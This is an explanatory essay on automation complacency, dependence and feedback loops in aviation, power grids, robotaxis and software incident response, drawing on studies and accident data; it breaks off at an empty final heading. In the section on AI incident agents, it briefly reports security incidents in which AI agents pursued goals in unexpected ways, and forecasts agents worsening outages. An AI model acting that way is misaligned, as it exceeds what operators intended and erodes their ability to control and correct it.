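# Do human-AI feedback loops stabilise or destabilise infrastructure and markets? The evidence on automation dependence and complacency

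## Feedback, dependence and complacency: the basic ideas

People who run power grids, aircraft, cloud computing services and financial markets share the work with automated systems, and each side adjusts to the other. How closely operators watch the machine, and how often they practise, depends on how well the machine has been working. The machine's behaviour depends on how people set it and the inputs they give it, and an AI system that learns from data also depends on what people did in the past. A feedback loop is a chain of effects in which a system's output influences its later behaviour. The question is whether such loops make the combined system of people and machines better or worse at absorbing shocks, such as a failed sensor, a lost transmission line or a sudden wave of selling.

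Adaptive cruise control is an everyday example. It holds a car at a set speed and slows it when the vehicle ahead gets too close. A driver who has used it for a month without trouble may stop being ready to brake and let their attention drift. Lee and Seppelt's handbook chapter, *Human Factors in Automation Design*, diagrams a version that stops controlling the car when the situation calls for braking harder than 0.2 g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. The driver then has to do the hard braking, possibly when paying the least attention. The cars behind may have the same device, each reacting to the braking of the car ahead.

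### Systems, feedback and resilience

A socio-technical system is the people, machines, rules and organisations that together do a job. In this sense, a power grid includes the control room, the shift rota and the rules on who may disconnect a city, as well as the wires. This wide definition is useful because a change to one part often shifts problems to another. Lee and Seppelt recount that when paper mills automated, operators moved from the plant floor to control rooms and lost the vibrations, sounds and smells by which many of them had judged the process.

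Damping feedback shrinks a disturbance. When a room cools, for example, a thermostat turns on the heating and the room warms again. Amplifying feedback enlarges a disturbance, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the hum becomes a howl. Engineers call these negative and positive feedback, though "positive" here does not mean good. The same loop can do either. Someone who nudges a shower tap and waits will settle on a comfortable temperature, while someone who wrenches it, feels no change for five seconds and wrenches it again will swing between scalding and freezing. The result depends on how the delay combines with the gain, which is how strongly a controller, person or trader responds to a given deviation.

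Reliability means that failures are rare, while resilience is the ability to keep working through a shock and recover from it. If one town loses power for an hour every year and another loses it for a full day once every 24 years, both spend the same number of hours without power over the long run, but the second has the more reliable supply. Its hospital, however, has to get through a whole day without mains power, possibly with nobody on duty who has handled a blackout before. Automation can raise reliability while lowering resilience, so a good safety record in ordinary years does not settle whether it stabilises a system.

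### The operator loop

The operator loop runs between people and the automation they supervise. When the automation works well, people trust it, so they check it less and do the task by hand less often. When it fails, they notice late and are out of practice at taking over, which makes recovery harder. Lee and Seppelt describe a vicious cycle of this sort. In their example, a poorly trained operator disengages from monitoring, comes to rely too much on the automation, loses skill and disengages further. In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) calls the result the automation conundrum. As a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, its operators know less about what is going on and are less likely to be able to take over when they must.

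This loop also has a damping side. When people see a failure, they trust the machine less and go back to checking it, and their trust can stay low for some time even after the machine is performing well again. But this correction depends on visible failures, which are rare in a very reliable machine. According to Lee and Seppelt, trust also lags behind changes in performance and sometimes responds to irrelevant details such as the colours and layout of the screen.

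People may also trade a safety gain for something else, such as speed. Antilock brakes let drivers steer during an emergency stop, but drivers who have them tend to go faster and follow other cars more closely, which is one reason the expected safety benefit did not appear. These examples all concern older automation, which did not learn from its users.

### The interaction loop

In the interaction loop, many automated actors, or many people following automated advice, respond to one another's effects on something they share, such as a road or a price. This can happen even when everyone is paying attention. With adaptive cruise control, for example, each car responds to the one ahead, and Lee and Seppelt warn that if designers neglect this, the speed of the whole stream of traffic can oscillate.

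Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI coevolution* that navigation apps may similarly jam the roads if they send too many drivers the same way, even when the directions suit each driver. They cite a traffic-simulator study by Cornacchia and colleagues in which travel times and carbon dioxide emissions could rise once the share of drivers using such services crossed a threshold. The simulation shows what can happen on a modelled road network, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real cities.

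For a market version, suppose several funds run programs that sell when a price drops by a set amount. A fall triggers one program, its selling pushes the price lower, and the lower price triggers the next. This can happen even if every program works as its owner intended and every owner is watching the screen. Correlated behaviour means many actors making the same move at the same time. One cause is herding, in which traders follow other people's trades instead of their own information. But the funds could also move together without reacting to one another, because they bought the same model or trained on the same data. Concealing trades might reduce herding, but it would not reduce correlation caused by a shared model.

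With current AI systems, the automated side can adapt too. Pedreschi and colleagues describe this cycle in recommender systems, the algorithms that suggest products, posts or routes. Users' choices become training data, and the retrained system then influences their next choices, which are fed back in turn. One of their examples is a simulation by Ensign and colleagues of software that predicts where crime will occur. Police went to the districts with the highest predictions and found more crime there because they were present, and their reports raised the predictions further. Over many rounds, the simulated distribution of crime drifted away from the historical record. Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction that made police less likely to be sent back to a district as crimes discovered there entered the data, so a fairly small change in the rule could alter how the whole loop behaved.

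Confusing the operator loop with the interaction loop leads to the wrong remedy. Better training may help a ship's officer notice a failed instrument, but it will not stop fifty trading programs from selling into one another. Both loops can, however, contribute to the same failure. Some automation acts within milliseconds to seconds, too fast for people to monitor it and respond in time. Even a fully alert person would be too late to interrupt an interaction loop at that speed, and someone who had not done the job by hand for a year would take longer to respond.

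### Complacency, bias, awareness, skill and dependence

Five terms describe what can go wrong on the human side, and writers often use them loosely. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which Lee and Seppelt use throughout their chapter, helps to distinguish them. The ship lost its satellite positioning signal, and the navigation system fell back on estimating position from speed and heading. For more than 24 hours the crew followed an electronic chart that showed the ship on its intended course while it drifted many miles away. They did not heed nearby boats, lights on the shore or the changed colour of the water over the shoals, and they discovered the failure when the ship ran aground.

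Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure risk warrants, so that people miss its failures or notice them late. An officer who goes a day without comparing the chart with any independent source is complacent. Automation bias means following wrong automated advice, or failing to act because the system gave no warning, despite other available evidence. An officer who sees the water change colour but holds course because the chart shows deep water has that evidence and gives the chart too much weight.

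Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, split automation bias into errors of omission, where a person does nothing because no alert came, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong direction. In their starkest case, which involved no AI, users of a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office accepted its errors despite substantial contrary evidence, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement.

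In practice, complacency and omission errors are hard to separate. Kahn and colleagues treat the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, as automation bias, but it surely involved complacency as well. When the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored repeated alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. Errors of commission are easier to distinguish from complacency, since people can make them while looking straight at the evidence.

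Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts a definition with three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean, and projecting their state in the near future. On the *Royal Majesty*, these would have been seeing the lights, realising that the ship was off its track, and foreseeing the shoal. Complacency can lead to a loss of situation awareness, but a diligent crew can lose it too. The ship's chart display did not indicate the quality of the data behind it, so an officer who studied it every five minutes would still have been wrong about where the ship was.

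Deskilling is the loss of ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over a task. An attentive, aware crew could spot the lost signal at once and get out the paper chart, but still plot the position slowly and wrongly because nobody has done it for three years. Some airline pilots guard against this by switching off the autopilot and flying by hand.

Automation dependence means that people or organisations can no longer do a task adequately without the automated system. It can result from deskilling or from reduced staffing. Automation lets some cargo ships and tankers sail with 8 to 12 crew, compared with the 30 to 40 that Lee and Seppelt say were required four decades earlier. Even if everyone aboard is an excellent sailor, a crew that small may be too few to run the ship if the automation fails. People can also lose some skill without becoming dependent, as when a pilot's hand-flying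 has slipped a little but the pilot can still land safely.

### When reliance is justified

Operators are complacent when they check less than the risk of failure warrants, given what they could have known beforehand. A missed failure does not prove complacency, because nobody can check everything all the time, and an operator who tried would neglect other work.

Suppose each check costs c, failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, and an unnoticed failure does damage L per hour. Checking every T hours costs c/T per hour. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so expected damage is λLT/2 per hour. The total is lowest when T = √(2c/λL).

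In an invented example, a check costs 1 unit, an unnoticed failure costs 500 units an hour, and the machine fails once in 1,000 hours. The best interval between checks is 2 hours, and an average failure lasts 1 hour and costs 500 units. If the machine becomes a hundred times more reliable, the best interval rises to 20 hours. The combined cost of checking and damage falls to a tenth of its earlier level, but an average failure now lasts 10 hours and costs 5,000 units. Sensible reliance on a better machine has made failures rarer but more damaging, even though no one was complacent. This suggests that more conscientious operators would not be enough to prevent worse failures.

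The calculation of how often to check automation rests on assumptions that may not hold for infrastructure. Damage may grow disproportionately the longer a fault lasts, as when one overloaded power line brings down others, which makes long gaps between checks much less attractive. The damage may also fall on other people, so that a level of checking that suits one firm is too low for everyone else. Reliability also doesn't affect the best checking rate in every model. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* worked out the best checking pattern for a flight simulation with one automated task, and the pattern was the same whatever the automation's reliability. The standard for adequate checking has to come from the particular task, and researchers who allege complacency should state the standard they used.

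The standard may be harder to set for AI systems. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) lists difficulty in understanding AI and a lack of clarity about its limitations among the problems for people who work with it. An operator who cannot tell where a system is likely to fail cannot easily judge how much checking it needs.

### Four stages of automation

"Automation" covers very different divisions of labour between people and machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It follows the steps a person would take: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a grid control room, software at the first step collects meter readings and sorts alarms. At the second it estimates whether losing one line would overload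 another, at the third it recommends which generator to turn up, and at the fourth it sends the command.

The degree of automation is how much of the whole task the machine does across these stages. It is low when a trader buys a computer's price forecast but decides alone what to trade, and high when a fund's program reads the data, makes the forecast, picks the order and sends it. Degree also varies within a stage. A display that hides less urgent alarms is more automated than one that highlights the urgent ones and leaves the rest in view, because it limits what the operator can see.

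The likely failure depends on the arrangement. Lee and Seppelt suggest that on a flight deck, where the automation has many modes, skill loss may matter less than confusion about which mode is active. When automation gathers the information, the danger is often that people never see what it left out. The *Royal Majesty*'s trouble began at this stage, with a lost signal.

There are roughly three views on how all this affects large systems. Some hold that automation makes them more stable, because machines correct disturbances faster and more consistently than people can. Others hold that dependence on automation makes them fragile, because the attention, skill and spare staff needed to handle a rare failure decline while the machine is working well. Still others hold that either can happen, depending on things engineers and regulators can measure, such as how strongly and quickly each part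 responds and how similar the automated actors are.

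## The case that automation makes systems more stable

People who think automation makes systems more stable claim that it keeps disturbances smaller and ends them sooner than if people did the same work unaided. This can be true even if machines sometimes fail. Operators may well become less attentive and less practised, but the whole system still becomes safer if the machine prevents more failures than the operators' decline causes.

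A machine can respond within a fraction of a second, before a deviation grows, and it responds the same way at any hour. People also create disturbances. They get tired or drunk, misread instruments and brake too hard, and in experiments on a circular track ordinary drivers have produced stop-and-go waves with nothing blocking the road. Some research on electronic trading also finds that it calms markets on ordinary days. On this view, an automated system should be compared with the record of the people it replaces or assists, since no faultless alternative exists.

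### Terrain and collision warnings in aircraft

In aviation, "controlled flight into terrain" is an accident in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle. Early ground-proximity alarms measured the height directly below the aircraft, so they gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. The terrain awareness and warning system, which airlines began to fit in the 1990s, compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the terrain. It sounds a caution first and then an order to pull up, but the pilots still fly the aircraft.

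Fatal collisions with terrain have nearly disappeared among modern jets. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers Western-built jets that carry more than 40 passengers. Their rate of fatal terrain collisions fell by 94% over the last 20 years, while the share of flights with terrain warnings and computerised flight management rose from 68% to 99%. The generation of jets that introduced these systems, along with electronic cockpit displays, had an 87% lower rate of these collisions than the generation before. In the newest generation, computers also block commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe limits. Those jets had no fatal terrain collisions in the last decade, and their rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents over their whole service life was 91% lower than the previous generation's.

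Airbus sells aircraft, but it also credits regulation, training and safety culture, and a rough calculation supports sharing the credit. Suppose equipped aircraft have 87% fewer terrain collisions than the rest. Raising their share of flights from 68% to 99% would then cut the overall rate by about 66%. To explain the full 94%, the equipment would have to prevent about 99% of these accidents. Either the later versions are that effective or other changes account for much of the decline. Accident counts also change for reasons unrelated to equipment. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counted 101 accidents among airliners of all types in 2025, 28% fewer than in 2024, although cockpits did not change enough in a year to explain that drop.

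Collision avoidance is harder to judge from accident counts, because airliners rarely collide in the air. *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022) describes the equipment as a last resort, independent of air traffic control, that recommends a climb or descent when it detects a risk of collision. The equipment queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each could reach its closest point. If both aircraft carry it, the two units coordinate, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. In simulated encounters where both crews obey, the risk of a near collision drops to about 1.6% of what it would be without the system.

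Real crews often don't follow TCAS commands. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, used radar records from nine million flight hours in the busiest European airspace. They found 1,176 initial commands that had lasted at least eight seconds and checked whether each aircraft then climbed, descended or levelled off as ordered. Crews followed 38% of the commands, according to *What's Going On Up There*, Drozdowski and Michalski's article on the first results. That figure somewhat understates compliance, because the design standard gives pilots five seconds to react and a level aircraft then needs about three more to reach the required rate of descent, so some crews were still responding correctly when checked at eight seconds. Compliance was markedly better at 12 seconds,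 though crews still flew almost a third of the commands incorrectly. According to FlightGlobal, up to 22% of reactions to some commands went in the opposite direction.

In the radar study, the vertical gap between aircraft was larger when crews followed the command than when they did not. Defenders of automation take this as evidence that the machine's advice is good and that people are the weak part of the system. Manufacturers have drawn the same conclusion, and Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre through the autopilot and flight director, which moves the task closer to full automation. But the study also means that the simulated benefit overstates the real one, because the simulation assumes that pilots follow the command.

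Collision-avoidance equipment has limits even when pilots make no mistakes. In January 2025 a regional jet and a military helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was about to land, and the equipment does not issue climb or descend commands that close to the ground.

### Frequency control on the power grid

The argument from speed is strongest for the power grid, where nobody could respond to a sudden loss of power by hand. An alternating-current grid runs at a set frequency, 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe, as long as generation matches demand. When a power station fails, the remaining generators at first supply the shortfall from their rotational energy, which slows them down. If the grid loses power P and its rotating machines store energy E, frequency f initially falls at a rate of fP/(2E).

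If a hypothetical grid storing 200 gigawatt-seconds of spinning energy loses a 1-gigawatt power station, its frequency falls at 0.125 Hz per second. In Britain, relays start to disconnect customers at 48.8 Hz, a level this grid would reach in under ten seconds at that rate. With half as much spinning energy, it would take less than five seconds, barely enough time for a control-room engineer to read the alarm.

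Generators therefore respond on their own. Each has a governor that measures the frequency locally and raises output in proportion to the fall. The governor's gain sets that proportion. With a typical gain, a drop of 2 Hz would call for the generator's whole capacity, so a drop of 0.2 Hz calls for a tenth of it. This proportional response lets hundreds of generators share the work without communicating, but it only stops the fall. Slower controls or human dispatchers bring the frequency back to 50 Hz over the following minutes. Batteries do the same job as governors faster, changing their output within about a second, because they have no steam valve to open or turbine to speed up. Their speed matters more as wind and solar farms replace spinning generators and less energy is stored in rotation.

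Britain's grid had a severe test on 9 August 2019, and its system operator published the measurements. Lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and within seconds the grid lost most of the output of a large offshore wind farm and part of a gas-fired station. About 1,000 megawatts of automatic reserve, including several hundred in batteries, stopped the fall in frequency at about 49.1 Hz. Frequency had begun to recover when more of the gas station failed, which took it down to 48.8 Hz. Relays then cut off about 1.1 million customers. Frequency was back at 50 Hz roughly five minutes after the strike, and the network companies had reconnected everyone within about 45 minutes.

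Altogether the grid lost nearly 1,900 megawatts, almost twice what the reserve could cover. The automatic layers still kept the blackout short and partial. Because the shock was larger than the operator had planned for, this is evidence about resilience as well as reliability. But some automatic responses made the disturbance worse. Protective devices on small generators reacted to it by disconnecting them, which added about 500 megawatts to the loss.

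### Driverless cars

Terrain warnings and grid governors are older automation that follows fixed rules. The best evidence on current AI comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Remote staff can advise a car that meets something unusual, but the cars have no driver who could become complacent, which limits how far the results apply to other vehicles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that systems that need a supervising driver carry different risks, including too much trust in the system.

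The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a US research organisation funded entirely by car insurers, according to *Driving Automation Research Program*, a presentation by its researcher Teoh (2019). Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while about half of all crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. For the IIHS study of Waymo, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore reviewed the companies' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's cars in driverless operation accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

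The human crash rate was calculated from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same areas and years. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Its advantage ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, but in Austin its crash rate was 4% higher, based on few miles.

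This method counts every Waymo crash that people would be required to report, but only the human crashes that were actually reported, which biases the comparison against Waymo. Other features favour Waymo. Half of its crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes injure fewer people. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Defenders can fairly answer that these drivers belong in the baseline because they are on the road, but a robotaxi prevents less harm when it replaces a sober professional than when it replaces a drunk driver. Waymo says that no public data would allow a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

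Waymo's own *Safety Impact* report covers more driving, with 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. It gives a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. Waymo bases the benchmark on police crash records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that allowance, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

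The choice of benchmark can still matter a lot. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The two studies cover different periods and types of crash and use different baselines, so they don't contradict each other, but neither figure alone measures the overall safety advantage. Both studies are also weakened by their reliance on mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily, and other robotaxi companies don't disclose theirs.

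Giving human drivers newer cars would close little of the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general population of drivers, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with driver assistance. The advantage has lasted as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a Waymo study at 7.1 million miles that found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes, which is close to the current figure, based on nearly forty times the distance.

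These results are better than some researchers expected. In 2020 IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* analysed the causes of human crashes and reported that sharper perception and freedom from incapacity would prevent only about a third of them. Avoiding the rest would depend on how companies programmed the cars to behave. Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, so part of the gain may come from consistently cautious driving rather than better sensors. The evidence on deaths is much thinner. The US rate of slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles would imply about three deaths over the whole distance Waymo has driven, and Waymo says this is too few miles to compare fatal crashes.

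### Rare failures and the defenders' reply

Fewer routine accidents do not show that rare, system-wide failures have become fewer or smaller. Crash rates count each crash as a separate event, and most are. But Waymo's cars share software, so a single fault could affect many of them at once, as could an outside event such as a city power cut. Researchers would learn very little about a once-in-fifty-years event from another hundred million miles of driving, although they would learn a lot about collisions at junctions.

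Suppose a transport system has 1,000 units of accident damage a year. Automation cuts this to 200 but adds a 2% chance each year of a fleet-wide failure that does 50,000 units of damage. Average damage rises to 200 + 1,000 = 1,200 units a year. Yet there is about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of no such failure in 20 years, in which case the record would show only an 80% improvement. More generally, if failures occur independently at a constant rate, n years without one rule out only rates above about 3/n a year, at 95% confidence, so 20 years without a failure are compatible with an average of one every seven years.

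Defenders of automation can point out that these numbers are invented. If the fleet-wide failure did 20,000 units of damage instead, the average would be 600, still well below the human figure. People cause rare disasters too, so these should be compared with a human baseline, just as ordinary crashes are. Delay also does harm. Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound unless the early cars bring a risk of shared failure large enough to outweigh the harm they prevent.

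Defenders can also argue that engineers can correct a machine's fault in every copy, whereas nobody can retrain every pilot at once. The 2002 collision over Überlingen in southern Germany, which killed 71 people, exposed a fault of this kind. A controller told one crew to descend while their collision-avoidance system was telling them to climb. They descended, and so did the other crew, who were following their own system. The software should have reversed its commands but did not. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS Safety Study* (2010) concludes that the next version, 7.1, would probably have prevented the accident. European rules later required that version, so the correction reached the fleet.

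The correction came slowly, though. The same flaw had played a part in a near collision off Yaizu, Japan, in 2001, more than a year before Überlingen, and EUROCONTROL was still listing severe incidents of this type in 2010. While engineers worked on the correction, every aircraft with the old version carried the fault. Learning from failure works best when the first failures are small and people recognise what they mean, which may not happen when a fault first appears across a whole fleet.

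The case for automation is stronger on the grid, where engineers built it specifically for rare, large shocks. In 2019 the relays that disconnected a million customers worked as designed, and the rest of Britain kept its power. But engineers had chosen frequency as the trigger in advance, and the relays would do much less against a failure that began elsewhere, such as in the control software.

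## The case that dependence on automation makes systems fragile

People who think automation makes systems fragile can accept that it prevents most everyday accidents. They worry about the failures that remain, which they expect to be handled by operators who have had little practice, in systems that have become harder to understand. Most of the argument comes from three sources that predate current AI: a psychologist's paper on control rooms, a sociologist's theory of accidents, and studies of workplaces that had just adopted new technology. Engineers now draw on this work when they discuss AI agents that repair software.

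### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) deals mainly with continuous-process industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators then have to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and she argued that automating the rest of the work makes them worse at both.

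An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, particularly the judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may take over with a novice's skill and make the plant swing in the same way. It is then hard to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from the operator's corrections.

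Automation also weakens operators' knowledge of the plant. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they remember best what they use often. This problem was partly hidden in the first automated plants because their operators had once run them by hand, but later generations could not be expected to have that experience. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to respond to an alarm doesn't have that time.

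People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. Having operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information than a person can process, nobody can check those decisions in real time.

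Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank has a slowly worsening leak, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further every hour and keeps the level normal. The level starts to drop only once the valve is fully open, so the operator doesn't learn of the leak until it is large.

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control briefly each shift or practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in. But she did not show that automation increases the total harm from accidents. Her paper contains no accident rates, and one experiment she cited found that pilots in a complex cockpit simulator had better overall control with an autopilot than without one.

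### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* sets out the theory's two main variables. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, as in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one step to warm another. A system is tightly coupled if it has so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can cover for an absent one.

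In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, a few small failures will occasionally combine in a way that designers didn't foresee and operators don't understand in time. Perrow called these rare accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system. Three Mile Island had four failures. Three had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half the core melted. The rest might have melted too, but someone who arrived about two hours into the accident noticed what the others had missed.

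Perrow's theory covers far more than automation, but automation can add feedback loops, interacting controls and indirect information, which are among his marks of a complex system. Safety equipment can also add complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

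Many famous disasters don't count as evidence for the theory. Perrow himself said that the Chernobyl explosion, the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and the gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, were not normal accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. When some computer systems failed in 2000 because they could not handle the new date, the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

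Dulac and colleagues agree that complexity and tight coupling increase risk, but they reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents in such systems are inevitable. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups, which does make a system more complex. Engineers can also simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control, for example, splits the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. Engineers can also prepare for accidents without foreseeing every cause, as they do when they fit ships with lifeboats.

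### Workarounds that hide weakness

David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who study how people work with technology, offer an explanation of why nobody notices a system becoming weaker. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, summarises the sequence they had described two years earlier:

1. A new technology brings new capabilities, and with them higher demands, a faster pace and closer links between parts of the system.
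2. Clumsy uses of the technology add further complications.
3. The people doing the work invent workarounds, because they still have to meet their targets.
4. The workarounds keep things running, so designers and managers don't see the complications.
5. Eventually something happens that the workarounds do not cover.
6. Reviewers blame human error.

The operators Bainbridge describes have too little to do, whereas those in the Woods and Dekker sequence are busy and often skilful, and their extra effort hides the weakness. If managers take the resulting good record as proof that the technology works unaided, they may cut the staff who were making it work.

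Woods also describes a "law of stretched systems", by which organisations use any improvement to do more work, faster. He cites a study of the Gulf War, in which designers had meant much of the new equipment to ease the burden on its operators, but commanders used it to demand more of them. Drivers responded to antilock brakes in a similar way, on a smaller scale.

The sequence is hard to test. The evidence for it comes from observational studies, which show that it happens but not how often new technology is introduced without it. Hidden workarounds also rarely appear in records, so an investigator can easily find the pattern after an accident but has little reason to look for it when there hasn't been one.

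### AI agents and software incidents

Companies that run online services keep engineers on call to deal with outages and other faults, known as incidents. AI agents now do part of this job. They read alerts and logs, suggest a cause and sometimes apply the fix. According to *AI in the SRE Loop* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post on site reliability engineering (keeping such services running), Microsoft has used more than 1,300 of these agents internally to deal with over 35,000 incidents. The agents investigate on their own, but a person must approve any change to a live system.

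Several engineers have applied Bainbridge's argument to these tools. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, points out that handling routine incidents lets engineers learn safely how their systems fail. He predicts that average repair time will fall for most incidents but rise sharply for complex ones. Kalache has a commercial interest, because his employer, Rootly, helped build the kind of incident simulation he recommends, although Bainbridge recommended simulators too. PagerDuty, which also sells incident tools, warns that engineers will be responsible for systems they never touched.

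Great Circle (2026) argues that operational work keeps engineers aware of what a system is doing, and that companies notice this only after they have automated the work. It also reports Fred Hebert's observation that vendors market AI coding tools as partners for engineers but AI operations tools as replacements for them. A company that sees operations as drudgery will probably spend too little on keeping people who understand its systems.

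Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, applies the Woods and Dekker sequence to a hypothetical agent that helps with incidents. The agent summarises logs but omits the unusual detail that a veteran would have spotted. Experienced engineers learn to cross-check it. Newer ones, who have always had the agent, lack the knowledge to do so and rely on its diagnosis. Meanwhile the company rewards fast repairs and sets aside no time for checking. One day the agent leaves out a critical signal, the incident escalates, and reviewers conclude that the engineer should have verified the answer. The scenario illustrates how the pattern could occur but isn't evidence that it has.

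In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) replies to Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea that AI agents should respond to incidents first and page a person only when they meet something genuinely new. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but he thinks the agents will one day try to fix an incident that is beyond them and make it worse. The people who then step in will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. He points to recent security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents pursued their goals in ways that people had not expected.

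A rule like Microsoft's, that a person must approve each change, should prevent some of this. But the approver has to know the system well enough to recognise a bad repair, and Kalache expects engineers to lose that knowledge. These are all forecasts by practitioners, and none includes measurements showing that engineers have become slower at resolving hard incidents or that the worst outages have grown.

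### Counting the accidents

Automation can reduce accidents even when operators become complacent and lose skill, so those losses alone don't prove that a system has become less safe. Suppose operators who run a plant by hand face 100 faults a year and miss 5% of them, and each missed fault causes an accident, for a total of 5 a year. The company then installs automation that handles 99 of the faults. The operators grow complacent and miss the remaining fault half the time, which is ten times their old miss rate, but the plant now averages 0.5 accidents a year, a tenth of the earlier number.

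More generally, let h be the share of faults that people miss when working by hand, r the share of faults that automation leaves to them, and m the share of those remaining faults that they miss. Automation increases total harm only if each remaining accident does more than h/(rm) times as much harm as an accident did before. Here the threshold is 0.05/(0.01 × 0.5), or 10.

| Invented case | Faults left to people each year | Share missed | Accidents a year | Cost multiple at which automation does more harm |
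|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 100 | 5% | 5 | – |
| Automated, complacent operators | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | above 10 |
| Automated, operators miss everything | 1 | 100% | 1 | above 5 |
| Automated, with ten times the activity | 10 | 50% | 5 | above 1 |

Even operators who missed every remaining fault would have only one accident a year. Operators cannot miss more faults than automation leaves them, so automation reduces accidents whenever the share of faults it leaves them is smaller than the share they used to miss, however inattentive or unskilled they become.

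The example assumes that the number of faults stays at 100, but Woods's law of stretched systems gives reason to doubt this. If the company uses its better equipment to do ten times as much work, as in the last row, it may face 1,000 faults, leave 10 of them to its operators and return to 5 accidents a year. It would have fewer accidents per unit of work than before, but people living next to the plant would be no safer.

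The count of 100 may also leave out faults that people prevented. Cook, a physician, argues in the short treatise *How Complex Systems Fail* that practitioners create safety from moment to moment through small adjustments in their normal work. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) likewise treats the variability of human performance as indispensable. If automation removes those adjustments, or introduces faults of its own, more than one fault a year may reach the operators.

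### Why the remaining failures would have to be worse

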